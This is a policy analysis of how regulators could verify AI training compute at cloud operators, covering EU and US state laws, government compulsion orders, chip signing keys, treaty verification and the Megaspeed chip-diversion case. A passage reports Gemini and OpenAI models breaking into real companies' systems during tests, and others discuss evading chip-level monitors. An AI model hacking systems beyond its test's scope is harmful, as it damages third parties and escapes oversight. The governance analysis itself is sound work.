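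Hyperscalers rent out chips, supply them to their own AI labs, and use them to power products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI calls the relative size of these three uses "quite unclear". Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud division, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this half includes business customers' use of Gemini. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems. Outside analysts put Meta's split between frontier AI and recommender systems at roughly half and half in mid-2025, before the company shifted heavily towards frontier AI.

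By these figures, a customer-only rule would miss roughly a fifth of the world's working AI computing power. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI together used about 3.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's reference estimate for the number in operation at that time is 16 million. This estimate of self-supply is somewhat too high because Meta's lab uses some rented capacity. But it omits Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs, which makes it too low, perhaps by a lot, since Epoch AI considers it possible that they too have large amounts of computing power.

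The share could shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, have been adding it faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two such companies start with 20% of the world total, grow a third faster than everyone else, and double their share in two and a half years. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning chips, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If a company moves its training from rented machines to its own, customer checks no longer cover that training, even if its models stay the same.

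Large totals also make individual runs hard to see from outside. Take 79,000 H100 equivalents, about 5% of what Google DeepMind probably had, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (79,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

This one-twentieth of the lab's capacity could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in just over five weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of the lab's total capacity has a range about 1.5 million H100 equivalents wide, nearly twenty times what such a run would need. Because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) often relies on data about electrical power and spending. These data can show that a company is building on a huge scale, but they can't identify a single training run.

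### What binds the operator as a developer

If the operator trains models, laws on AI developers may apply to it regardless of its role in the cloud market. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 was the first to impose such duties. Companies had to notify the government of plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, describe how they would reduce the dangers, and disclose the results of tests by people trying to make the model misbehave (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Heim and colleagues noted that the order did not specify how to verify any of this. Since the order was revoked, the main binding duties have come from the European Union and individual US states.

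The EU AI Act deals most directly with computing power. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including details of the computing power used and the training time, and provide it on request.

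The Commission thus receives an actual figure, but the developer calculates it. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to estimate the total from the model's design or from the number, running time and speed of the chips. If the developer runs its own data centre, all the hardware figures except the chip's peak speed come from its own logs, and if it also designed the chip, it published that figure too. The Commission can demand further documents and access to a model for evaluation, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, officials must know that a model exists before they can request access to it.

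The general public learns much less. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names Google Ireland as the company responsible for the Gemini 3 Pro family and states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model. The EU's template for these summaries focuses on training data, so an outsider can't use one to check how many chips the developer used or for how long.

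California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also publish a report for each new model they release and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use. SB 53 therefore covers models that stay inside the company, which many other rules miss. But it doesn't require companies to report how much computing power they used, and they write the summaries themselves.

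New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in most respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it creates a state office to receive the reports. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could give an outsider access to the company's own records. How useful these audits are for overseeing computing power will depend on their scope, since an auditor who checks whether a company followed its published safety framework may never look at its cluster logs.

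| Law | Evidence about computing power | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission above 10^25 FLOP; total and training time in the technical documentation | The developer |
| SB 53 (California) | No figure; a filing implies that the company has a model above 10^26 operations | The developer |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | As in California | The developer |
| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from 2028) | Depends on whether auditors examine cluster logs and chip inventories | The developer, with an outside auditor |

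### Does developer law already cover the case?

A hyperscaler could reasonably object that developer laws already apply to whoever trains the model. Google has the same obligations for a model trained on its TPUs as OpenAI has for one trained on Microsoft's machines, so giving Google extra duties because it also owns the data center would regulate the same conduct twice.

Companies also disclose much more than these laws clearly require. thezvi counts 14 pages in Argon's model card and 217 in its safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also admits in the report that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several of the company's danger thresholds, which a firm determined to hide risks would be unlikely to volunteer.

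The objection is right about who has the duties. An example makes it easier to judge whether anyone could tell if the operator broke them. Suppose a hyperscaler trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only for internal research and tells nobody.

Under the EU Act, the hyperscaler might not have to submit a notification. The Act regulates models that a developer places on the European market and excludes most earlier research and development. One of its recitals also excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that intends to release the model later has a weaker claim to these exclusions, but only the company knows its plans until the release.

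SB 53 does apply to the silent hyperscaler, which breaks the law when it leaves the model out of its summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but the summary still looks complete to the office. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with the cost of the training run. An employee might speak up, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections are for staff who assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who noticed a large unexplained job in the cluster's schedule might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

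If a tenant such as OpenAI secretly trained the same model, it would owe the same duties as the hyperscaler, but its cloud provider would have months of bills and usage logs. A regulator with the power to demand these records could check the developer's filings against them, as Heim and colleagues proposed. When the hyperscaler is the developer, both the filings and the records come from the same company.

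A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model normally wants to sell it, so a hyperscaler that stays silent about a model it trains may seem unlikely. Once the model is on sale, the developer has to come forward, and journalists and rival labs examine the model within hours. Developer law therefore covers most of what a regulator needs for released models, although the regulator still has to take the company's word for the compute figure. The case for checking the operator rests on the months before release and on models that a company finds more valuable to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that catastrophic risks can arise before release, through theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own staff, or a model that escapes human control before its training is complete.

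### What outsiders could verify in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested how much the public learns when disclosure is up to the developer. In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by the security firm Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular had set up a closed environment with fictional companies, but the model got internet access by mistake. It guessed a password at a real company with the same name as a fictional one. In the other two cases, it used login details it found in public repositories.

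Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July, after discovering that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google says that Gemini stopped in each case once it recognised that the company was real, and that no damage occurred. It informed the three companies and, according to a spokesperson, notified authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

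This was a test of a finished model in an outside firm's environment, so it is not evidence that Google hides training runs. Google also did not clearly break a disclosure rule. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or a model that deceives its own developer, so it probably excludes a break-in that hurt nobody. Still, at least five organisations knew about the incidents before the public did. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to announce similar break-ins themselves. Each company's judgement and one newspaper's reporting determined what the public heard and when.

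OpenAI and Anthropic also announced pauses in training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for work aimed at deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Irish Times described the pause more broadly, as a two-week halt in the development of OpenAI's models. Anthropic stated in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a further pause in late September.

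Outsiders had almost no way to confirm any of this. A paused run leaves its chips free for other work, so the site's electricity use may barely change. Reinforcement learning also involves generating huge numbers of answers, which from outside can look much like serving customers. As landlords, Microsoft or Amazon could have checked whether a cluster reserved for a particular run had gone idle, but probably not whether the tenant had moved the same work elsewhere. If Google announced the same pause for Gemini, no landlord could check even that for the work Google does on TPUs in its own data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the break-ins by demanding that the companies pause development. A government that ordered such a pause would have to decide whose records count as proof.

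### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more promising commitment on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Both companies are tenants. Google and Meta, which own data centres, signed the White House accord of 29 September. AI companies promised stronger internal controls and monitoring in that accord, but Hindustan Times describes it as voluntary.

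An evaluator embedded in the company can learn far more than a regulator who reads its filings, because the evaluator can question the engineers, watch tests as they happen and notice when a published account leaves something out. But what evaluators learn can stay inside unless they are allowed to report to a regulator without the company's permission. In the Gemini case, Irregular knew about the break-ins by late July and told the affected labs, but the public learned of Google's from a newspaper seven weeks later.

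Evaluators also need a way to find models that nobody has shown them. Testing Argon, even for months, would not reveal a different model being trained in another building. To rule out a hidden model, the team would need a list of all the operator's chips and an account of what each was doing, including those assigned to cloud customers and advertising. At OpenAI or Anthropic, it could compare that account with the bills from the companies that rent them computing capacity. At Google, it could compare the number of TPUs with Broadcom's deliveries, but to check how they were used, it would need evidence from the chips themselves or access to the machines.

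## Testing the trust when a state compels the operator

A cloud operator that wants to follow the rules may receive a government order that it cannot lawfully refuse. Penalties for concealment give the operator a reason to report what it knows, but a secrecy order also penalizes disclosure, so even a law-abiding operator may file an incomplete report.

A state can give an operator four kinds of order that matter for AI chips: to supply computing capacity for a government project, to stay silent about what it knows, to cut off a customer, and to hand over keys or sign altered firmware. These orders rest on different laws, and a check that exposes one may not work against another.

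### Supplying capacity for a state project

The US Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the powers in the act's Title I. Defence agencies regularly use the priority power, including for software, to put their orders at the front of a company's queue. The president can also make a company accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has seldom used it since.

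The clearest attempt so far to use Title I of the DPA on an AI company was a threat against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to use the DPA if he refused, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that by the deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a different sanction.

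The legal argument depended on whether Claude without those restrictions was an existing product on new terms or a new product. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for "a service not performed", and it is unclear whether the government can use the DPA to force a company to make something new. Rozenshtein thinks the government arguably has the better case on the contract terms, because the allocation power is broad, but that forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be harder to defend.

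A cloud operator would have a weaker case against a Defense Production Act order than Anthropic. Amazon already rents out its chips by the hour, so a government demanding forty thousand of them would be asking for an existing service. A company that keeps its chips for its own products could argue that it sells no such service, though the Act's allocation power also covers facilities. Refusing an order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and go straight to court. He adds that a credible threat of an order may be enough to change a company's behaviour.

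The DPA's present status is less certain. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years. President Trump used a DPA financing power on 22 October, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports, so at least that part was apparently still in force. This does not show whether Title I was too.

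### Staying silent

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A directive can require a provider to give all necessary "information, facilities, or assistance" and to keep the operation secret. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a data centre for cloud computing had persuaded a secret court that the old definition did not cover it. Congress extended section 702 for only two years in 2024, so it was due to lapse in April 2026 unless renewed.

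This is a surveillance power. It could stop an operator from telling a regulator that intelligence officers were copying a tenant's messages, but it does not authorise anyone to hide a training run. A government that wanted to hide one would more likely use a classified contract, under which the operator's staff could face prosecution for describing the work.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which may require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups anywhere in the world. Apple did not confirm this, but two weeks later it withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new users in Britain.

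In April 2025 a British tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge secret. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new notice limited to British users' data. The public learned of the first order from a leak, and Apple's customers saw its effect when a feature disappeared. An order to keep quiet about a training run would cause no such visible change.

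Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches Chinese companies' operations abroad. No major cloud operator has publicly confirmed an order under Article 7, so the text is evidence of what Beijing could demand, not of how often it does.

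A state can also try to get around another state's secrecy order. In October 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Project Nimbus, Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. According to leaked documents, the companies had to send Israel a coded signal if a foreign court made them hand over Israeli data and forbade them to say so. The signal was a payment based on the foreign country's telephone code, so a disclosure to Italy (+39) would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. If the report is accurate, the operators had promised one government information that another could order them to withhold.

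### Cutting off a customer

A state can use an operator's ability to close accounts for purposes other than stopping violators, usually through sanctions law. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An operator's caution about one state's law can therefore interrupt a customer's work in another, even without an order that names the customer.

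The US government apparently dropped the DPA threat, then used a different power against Anthropic. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, which let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts. His announcement was first read much more broadly, as barring every company that does business with the Pentagon from doing any with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's computing power, are both defence contractors. In a discussion published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein called this reading "effectively a death sentence", because Anthropic would lose access to chips.

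The designation turned out to be narrower. Amodei said the Pentagon's notice covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, Fortune (2026) reported, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all continued to offer Claude outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. No cloud operator dropped Anthropic, but the episode showed that a government can put pressure on one without any law about cloud computing, by threatening the operator's own public contracts.

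Courts have so far disagreed about the designation. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the part that rested on a military procurement statute. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) quotes her finding that it was "illegal and baseless". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also noted that Hegseth had proposed using the DPA days earlier, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

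A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the part that rested on a 2018 supply-chain law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The courts reached different results mainly because they applied different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court required a hostile motive under the military statute, while the appeals court held that the 2018 law requires none.

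Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to reject the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

A state can also forbid an operator to cut it off. According to the Nimbus reports, Google and Amazon agreed not to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their terms. Microsoft, which does not hold that contract, disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025 after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. If the reported Nimbus terms are genuine, a regulator that counts on Google or Amazon to suspend a violator would have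 to check whether the violator is a government with such a contract.

### Handing over keys or signing altered firmware

The dispute between the FBI and Apple in 2016 is the closest precedent for an order to alter a chip's firmware. A federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in the San Bernardino attack. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so Apple would have had to write and sign a version without the limits on passcode guesses. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. In a similar case in New York, another magistrate judge denied the government's request.

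*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that AI chips with Secure Boot also accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This protects against a dishonest operator replacing the firmware, but it also gives a government one company to approach. A signed update could make a meter undercount or stop a chip from reporting at all. The FBI's weakness was that it relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly grants power to compel production, though courts might still resist making a company build something contrary to its own product.

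In 2013 a US court went further and ordered Lavabit, a small email service, to hand over the private keys that protected all its users' traffic, because the FBI wanted to monitor one account. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the keys as a printout in tiny type. The court fined him for each day he failed to provide a usable copy, so he handed over usable keys and closed the service.

The equivalent key for an AI chip is the secret in its root of trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their location. Extracting a key from a chip takes a laboratory and considerable skill, but if the manufacturer has kept a copy or can certify new keys, a government can get the same result with a court order.

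### When the verifier answers to the same state

Suppose the US government hires a hyperscaler to train a classified model with 10^26 operations. Every chip has an accurate meter that signs its readings, the hyperscaler tampers with nothing, and an office in the Commerce Department receives the correct total. The government can still exempt the project, classify the readings or tell the office to take no action.

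Many jurisdictions have such exemptions. The EU AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Relying on a chip's signature instead of the operator's statements therefore does not help a national regulator constrain its own government. The better evidence still helps the regulator act against an operator that breaks the rules on its own initiative, which is what most domestic regulation is for.

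Petrie and Aarne similarly distinguish domestic regulation from international agreements. In domestic regulation, they say, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how developers use their chips. Under an international agreement, there may be nobody all parties would trust to see that much of their AI programmes. For that case they propose flexHEG, a tamper-resistant device that checks a chip's work against agreed rules. Their domestic case assumes an honest operator. A domestic regulator can at least inspect and fine a dishonest operator, but it has little power over its own government.

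Parts of a government can check one another, however, and a signed record might help a court, a legislature or an inspector general restrain the executive. It would also give a whistleblower evidence that is harder to dismiss than a copied spreadsheet. The Anthropic litigation offers some support, since a judge blocked part of the Pentagon's action. But that ruling came nearly six months after the designation, and the next court upheld the other part. Anthropic could sue because it knew about the designation. If a government and a willing hyperscaler signed a secret contract, nobody would both know about it and have a reason to sue.

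On-chip controls can also add to a government's power. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that stops a chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorisation. This would be an effective way to stop an illegal training run, but a government could use it just as effectively to punish a company that had displeased it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

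### What a foreign verifier changes

The same chip evidence is more useful when the verifier is another state or a treaty body. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement on AI development. They assume governments are closely involved in the largest projects, so anyone trying to deceive the verifier would have a state's resources. Baker and colleagues likewise require that a verification method work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance".

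Under a treaty, the verifier can expect every declared chip to report at regular intervals. A secrecy order binds the operator and its staff, but if the state blocked a report or unplugged a chip, the verifier would still notice that the report was missing. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, much as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. The table compares the effects of the four kinds of order under the two arrangements.

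| Order to the operator | Verifier under the same state | Verifier beyond that state's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supply capacity for a state project | The state can exempt the project or keep the readings secret | The readings show the use, provided the verifier knows about the chips |
| Stay silent | The state decides who sees both the operator's report and the chip's | A missing report is visible and can count as a breach |
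| Cut off a customer | A remote lock gives the state another way to do it | A rule of joint approval can prevent misuse of the lock, but the operator can still close the account |
| Hand over keys or sign altered firmware | The state can produce valid signatures on false readings | The readings are reliable only if the keys the state can reach are not enough by themselves |

The condition in the table's first row is hard to meet because a state can keep some chips off the declared list. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Scher and Thiergart expect secret buildings to be difficult to detect, so they would track chips from the factories that make them. They warn that a group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

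A state also controls the territory where the data centre stands, so it can expel the inspectors, break open the servers and accept the diplomatic cost. Petrie and Aarne think that visible signs of tampering are enough if the aim is only to verify what happened, because large-scale tampering could not go unnoticed. If the aim is to guarantee future behaviour, they want the device to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get round the rules. Few governments would readily accept that condition for chips their economies depend on.

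Some verification methods don't rely on evidence from the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that international inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing security cameras, if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues add interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies, and a state may be able to use its intelligence agencies without the other side's consent. Staff in a country that punishes disclosure as treason may not talk, and Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Still, a state that had obtained a signing key would also have to fool the inspectors.

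### Compelling chip vendors and key holders

When a cloud operator buys its chips from a separate company, a regulator is protected against the operator forging its own records. The regulator has much less protection against a government that can give orders to both companies. Amazon and Nvidia have different interests, but both are American. To the Chinese government, it makes little difference that the US government would need to approach two companies when Amazon runs Nvidia's GPUs and only one when Google runs its own TPUs.

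China raised this concern publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a reduced-power chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking features, which the Chip Security Act would require. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and China also had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips.

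Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that hackers would eventually exploit any hidden control. He was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, because he opposed building such controls at all. But Nvidia had a strong interest in reassuring its Chinese customers, and a company that describes its current products truthfully may still be unable to promise how it would respond to a future order. Nvidia was also not rejecting all monitoring, as its later Fleet Intelligence requirement shows.

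An American court has since accepted reasoning close to China's. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the Washington appeals court upheld the designation of Anthropic partly because the company trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version for government users after deployment. If the ability to change its product is enough to make an American supplier a security risk to the Pentagon, China can make the same argument about a chip whose firmware only an American company can sign. Under a treaty that relied on such chips, China would have to trust that company and every government able to compel it.

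Moving a key abroad can change which state has the power to demand it. Until 2018 Apple kept the encryption keys for Chinese users' iCloud accounts in the United States, so Chinese authorities had to go through American courts to obtain the data. To comply with a new Chinese cybersecurity law, Apple then moved the accounts to a state-owned company's data centres and began storing the keys in China. The encryption stayed the same, but Reuters reported that Chinese authorities could now use their own legal system to obtain the data.

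Storing a key outside a state's territory may not protect it from that state, which can also give orders to whoever controls the key. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must produce customer data that it controls even if the data is stored abroad. A copy of a chip maker's signing key in Geneva would offer little protection if staff in California could use it, or if a court could order them to. For the same reason, a treaty body would need its own legal immunity and staff whom no single member state could prosecute for refusing an order.

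Petrie and Aarne propose that a device should accept new rules only after enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved them. If the United States and China each held one of the required approvals, neither government could change the rules just by giving an order to its own key holder. This does not address a flaw that the manufacturer put into the chip before delivery, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. They suggest external devices, vetted by all parties, that could be fitted to existing chips and would not require either side to trust the other's chip makers. They acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

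## Testing the trust when the operator's reports are false

An operator can file a false report even if it has no model of its own to hide and no secrecy order to obey. It may be protecting a customer it depends on, it may have lost track of its chips, or it may have believed something false that a customer told it.

An operator lies if someone there knows the true figure and the company reports a different one. It is negligent if nobody there knows the figure but ordinary care, such as counting the racks, would have revealed it. Sometimes even a careful operator can't know the figure, because only the customer does. In all three cases, an inspector sees two figures that disagree. To tell the cases apart, the inspector has to find out whether the correct figure existed anywhere in the company and who had seen it.

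Heavier penalties can deter lying and may push a careless company to keep better records. They have little effect on an operator that cannot give a better answer, though they might lead it to turn the customer away.

### Five statements and the records that could contradict them

A regime for AI chips needs an operator to state five things.

| What the operator states | What an error looks like to an inspector | Outside records that could contradict it |
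|---|---|---|
| How many chips it has | Serial numbers on the floor that are missing from the inventory, or the reverse | Delivery records of chip and server makers; customs entries; loan filings that list chips as collateral |
| Where they are | Empty racks, unopened crates, or a serial number that turns up at another site | The landlord's lease and power contract; warranty records; a location report signed by the chip |
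| Who uses them | An account whose bills a stranger pays, or staff logging in from a country the operator never mentioned | Bank records; company registers; the customer's own accounts |
| How much computing power each job took | Too few chip-hours for the electricity the site used | The customer's invoices; the electricity company's meter |
| What kind of job it was | A job logged as inference whose chips exchange data as they would in training | Seldom any, until the customer releases a model or an employee talks |

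There are fewer outside records for the items lower in the table. Chips are valuable, and the companies that make, ship, house and lend money against them all keep their own records. A training run leaves records mainly with the operator and, if there is one, the customer.

An operator also has less excuse for miscounting its own chips than for misreporting the purpose of a customer's job. Any competent company can find out how many chips it owns, so a wrong count is either a lie or negligence, and a regulator could reasonably punish it without proving which. But the operator may have copied a label like "inference" from the customer, so a regulator would do better to ask for what the operator measured, such as chips allocated, hours and network traffic.

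Inspectors would start with little public information, so a regulator would first need a list of data centre addresses. Hyperscalers do not disclose how many data centres they have built or how much capacity they have available, according to *Where are all the data centers*, from the opinion newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

An electricity meter can at least put a ceiling on how much computing took place. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts at full load, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Suppose the servers at a site never drew more than 10.2 megawatts during a 30-day month. The site can't have run more than about 8,000 H100s at full load, and if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total was at most

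8,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 operations

That ceiling is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the inspector could believe an operator that denied training such a large model that month. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, the ceiling would be about ten times higher, well above the threshold, and the inspector could not tell from the meter whether the denial was true. The inspector also has to know which chips are installed, since newer ones do more computation per kilowatt.

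### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The most closely examined dispute over how many chips an operator has and where they are concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud. It grew out of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). It rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its clients include the Chinese company Alibaba. US authorities are investigating whether some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven.

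In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the US Justice and Commerce departments said they had begun investigating in 2024, after monitoring for diverted chips revealed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that American and Singaporean officials then inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in the investigation, which Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes as criminal. The departments referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

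A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them anything under US export control. The department will normally refuse the licence, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

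Journalists have published much more detail, mostly by comparing statements with records kept by others. The Thai newspaper Thairath reports that Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to ship to China. But Nvidia staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the data centres, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data*.

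In December 2025 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its visits "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be". It also told Bloomberg that month that it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, without giving a number. A company may take delivery of chips before its data centre is ready, so finding them in a warehouse is not evidence of smuggling. A customs record and a count of working machines can therefore differ for months, and the gap may have an innocent explanation. US officials faced the same ambiguity in late 2024, when they reportedly found servers that should have been running still in sealed crates at a Malaysian site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

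Landlords' records could help a regulator check an operator's chip count. *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that BDC, Bain Capital's data-centre company, told its lenders in a February 2026 letter that another tenant had taken all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed. That is enough to run roughly 53,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or fewer Blackwell chips, which use more power. Megaspeed also operated at other sites, so the figure doesn't show that any chips are missing. A regulator that collected such letters from every landlord could add up the megawatts and compare them with the customs count.

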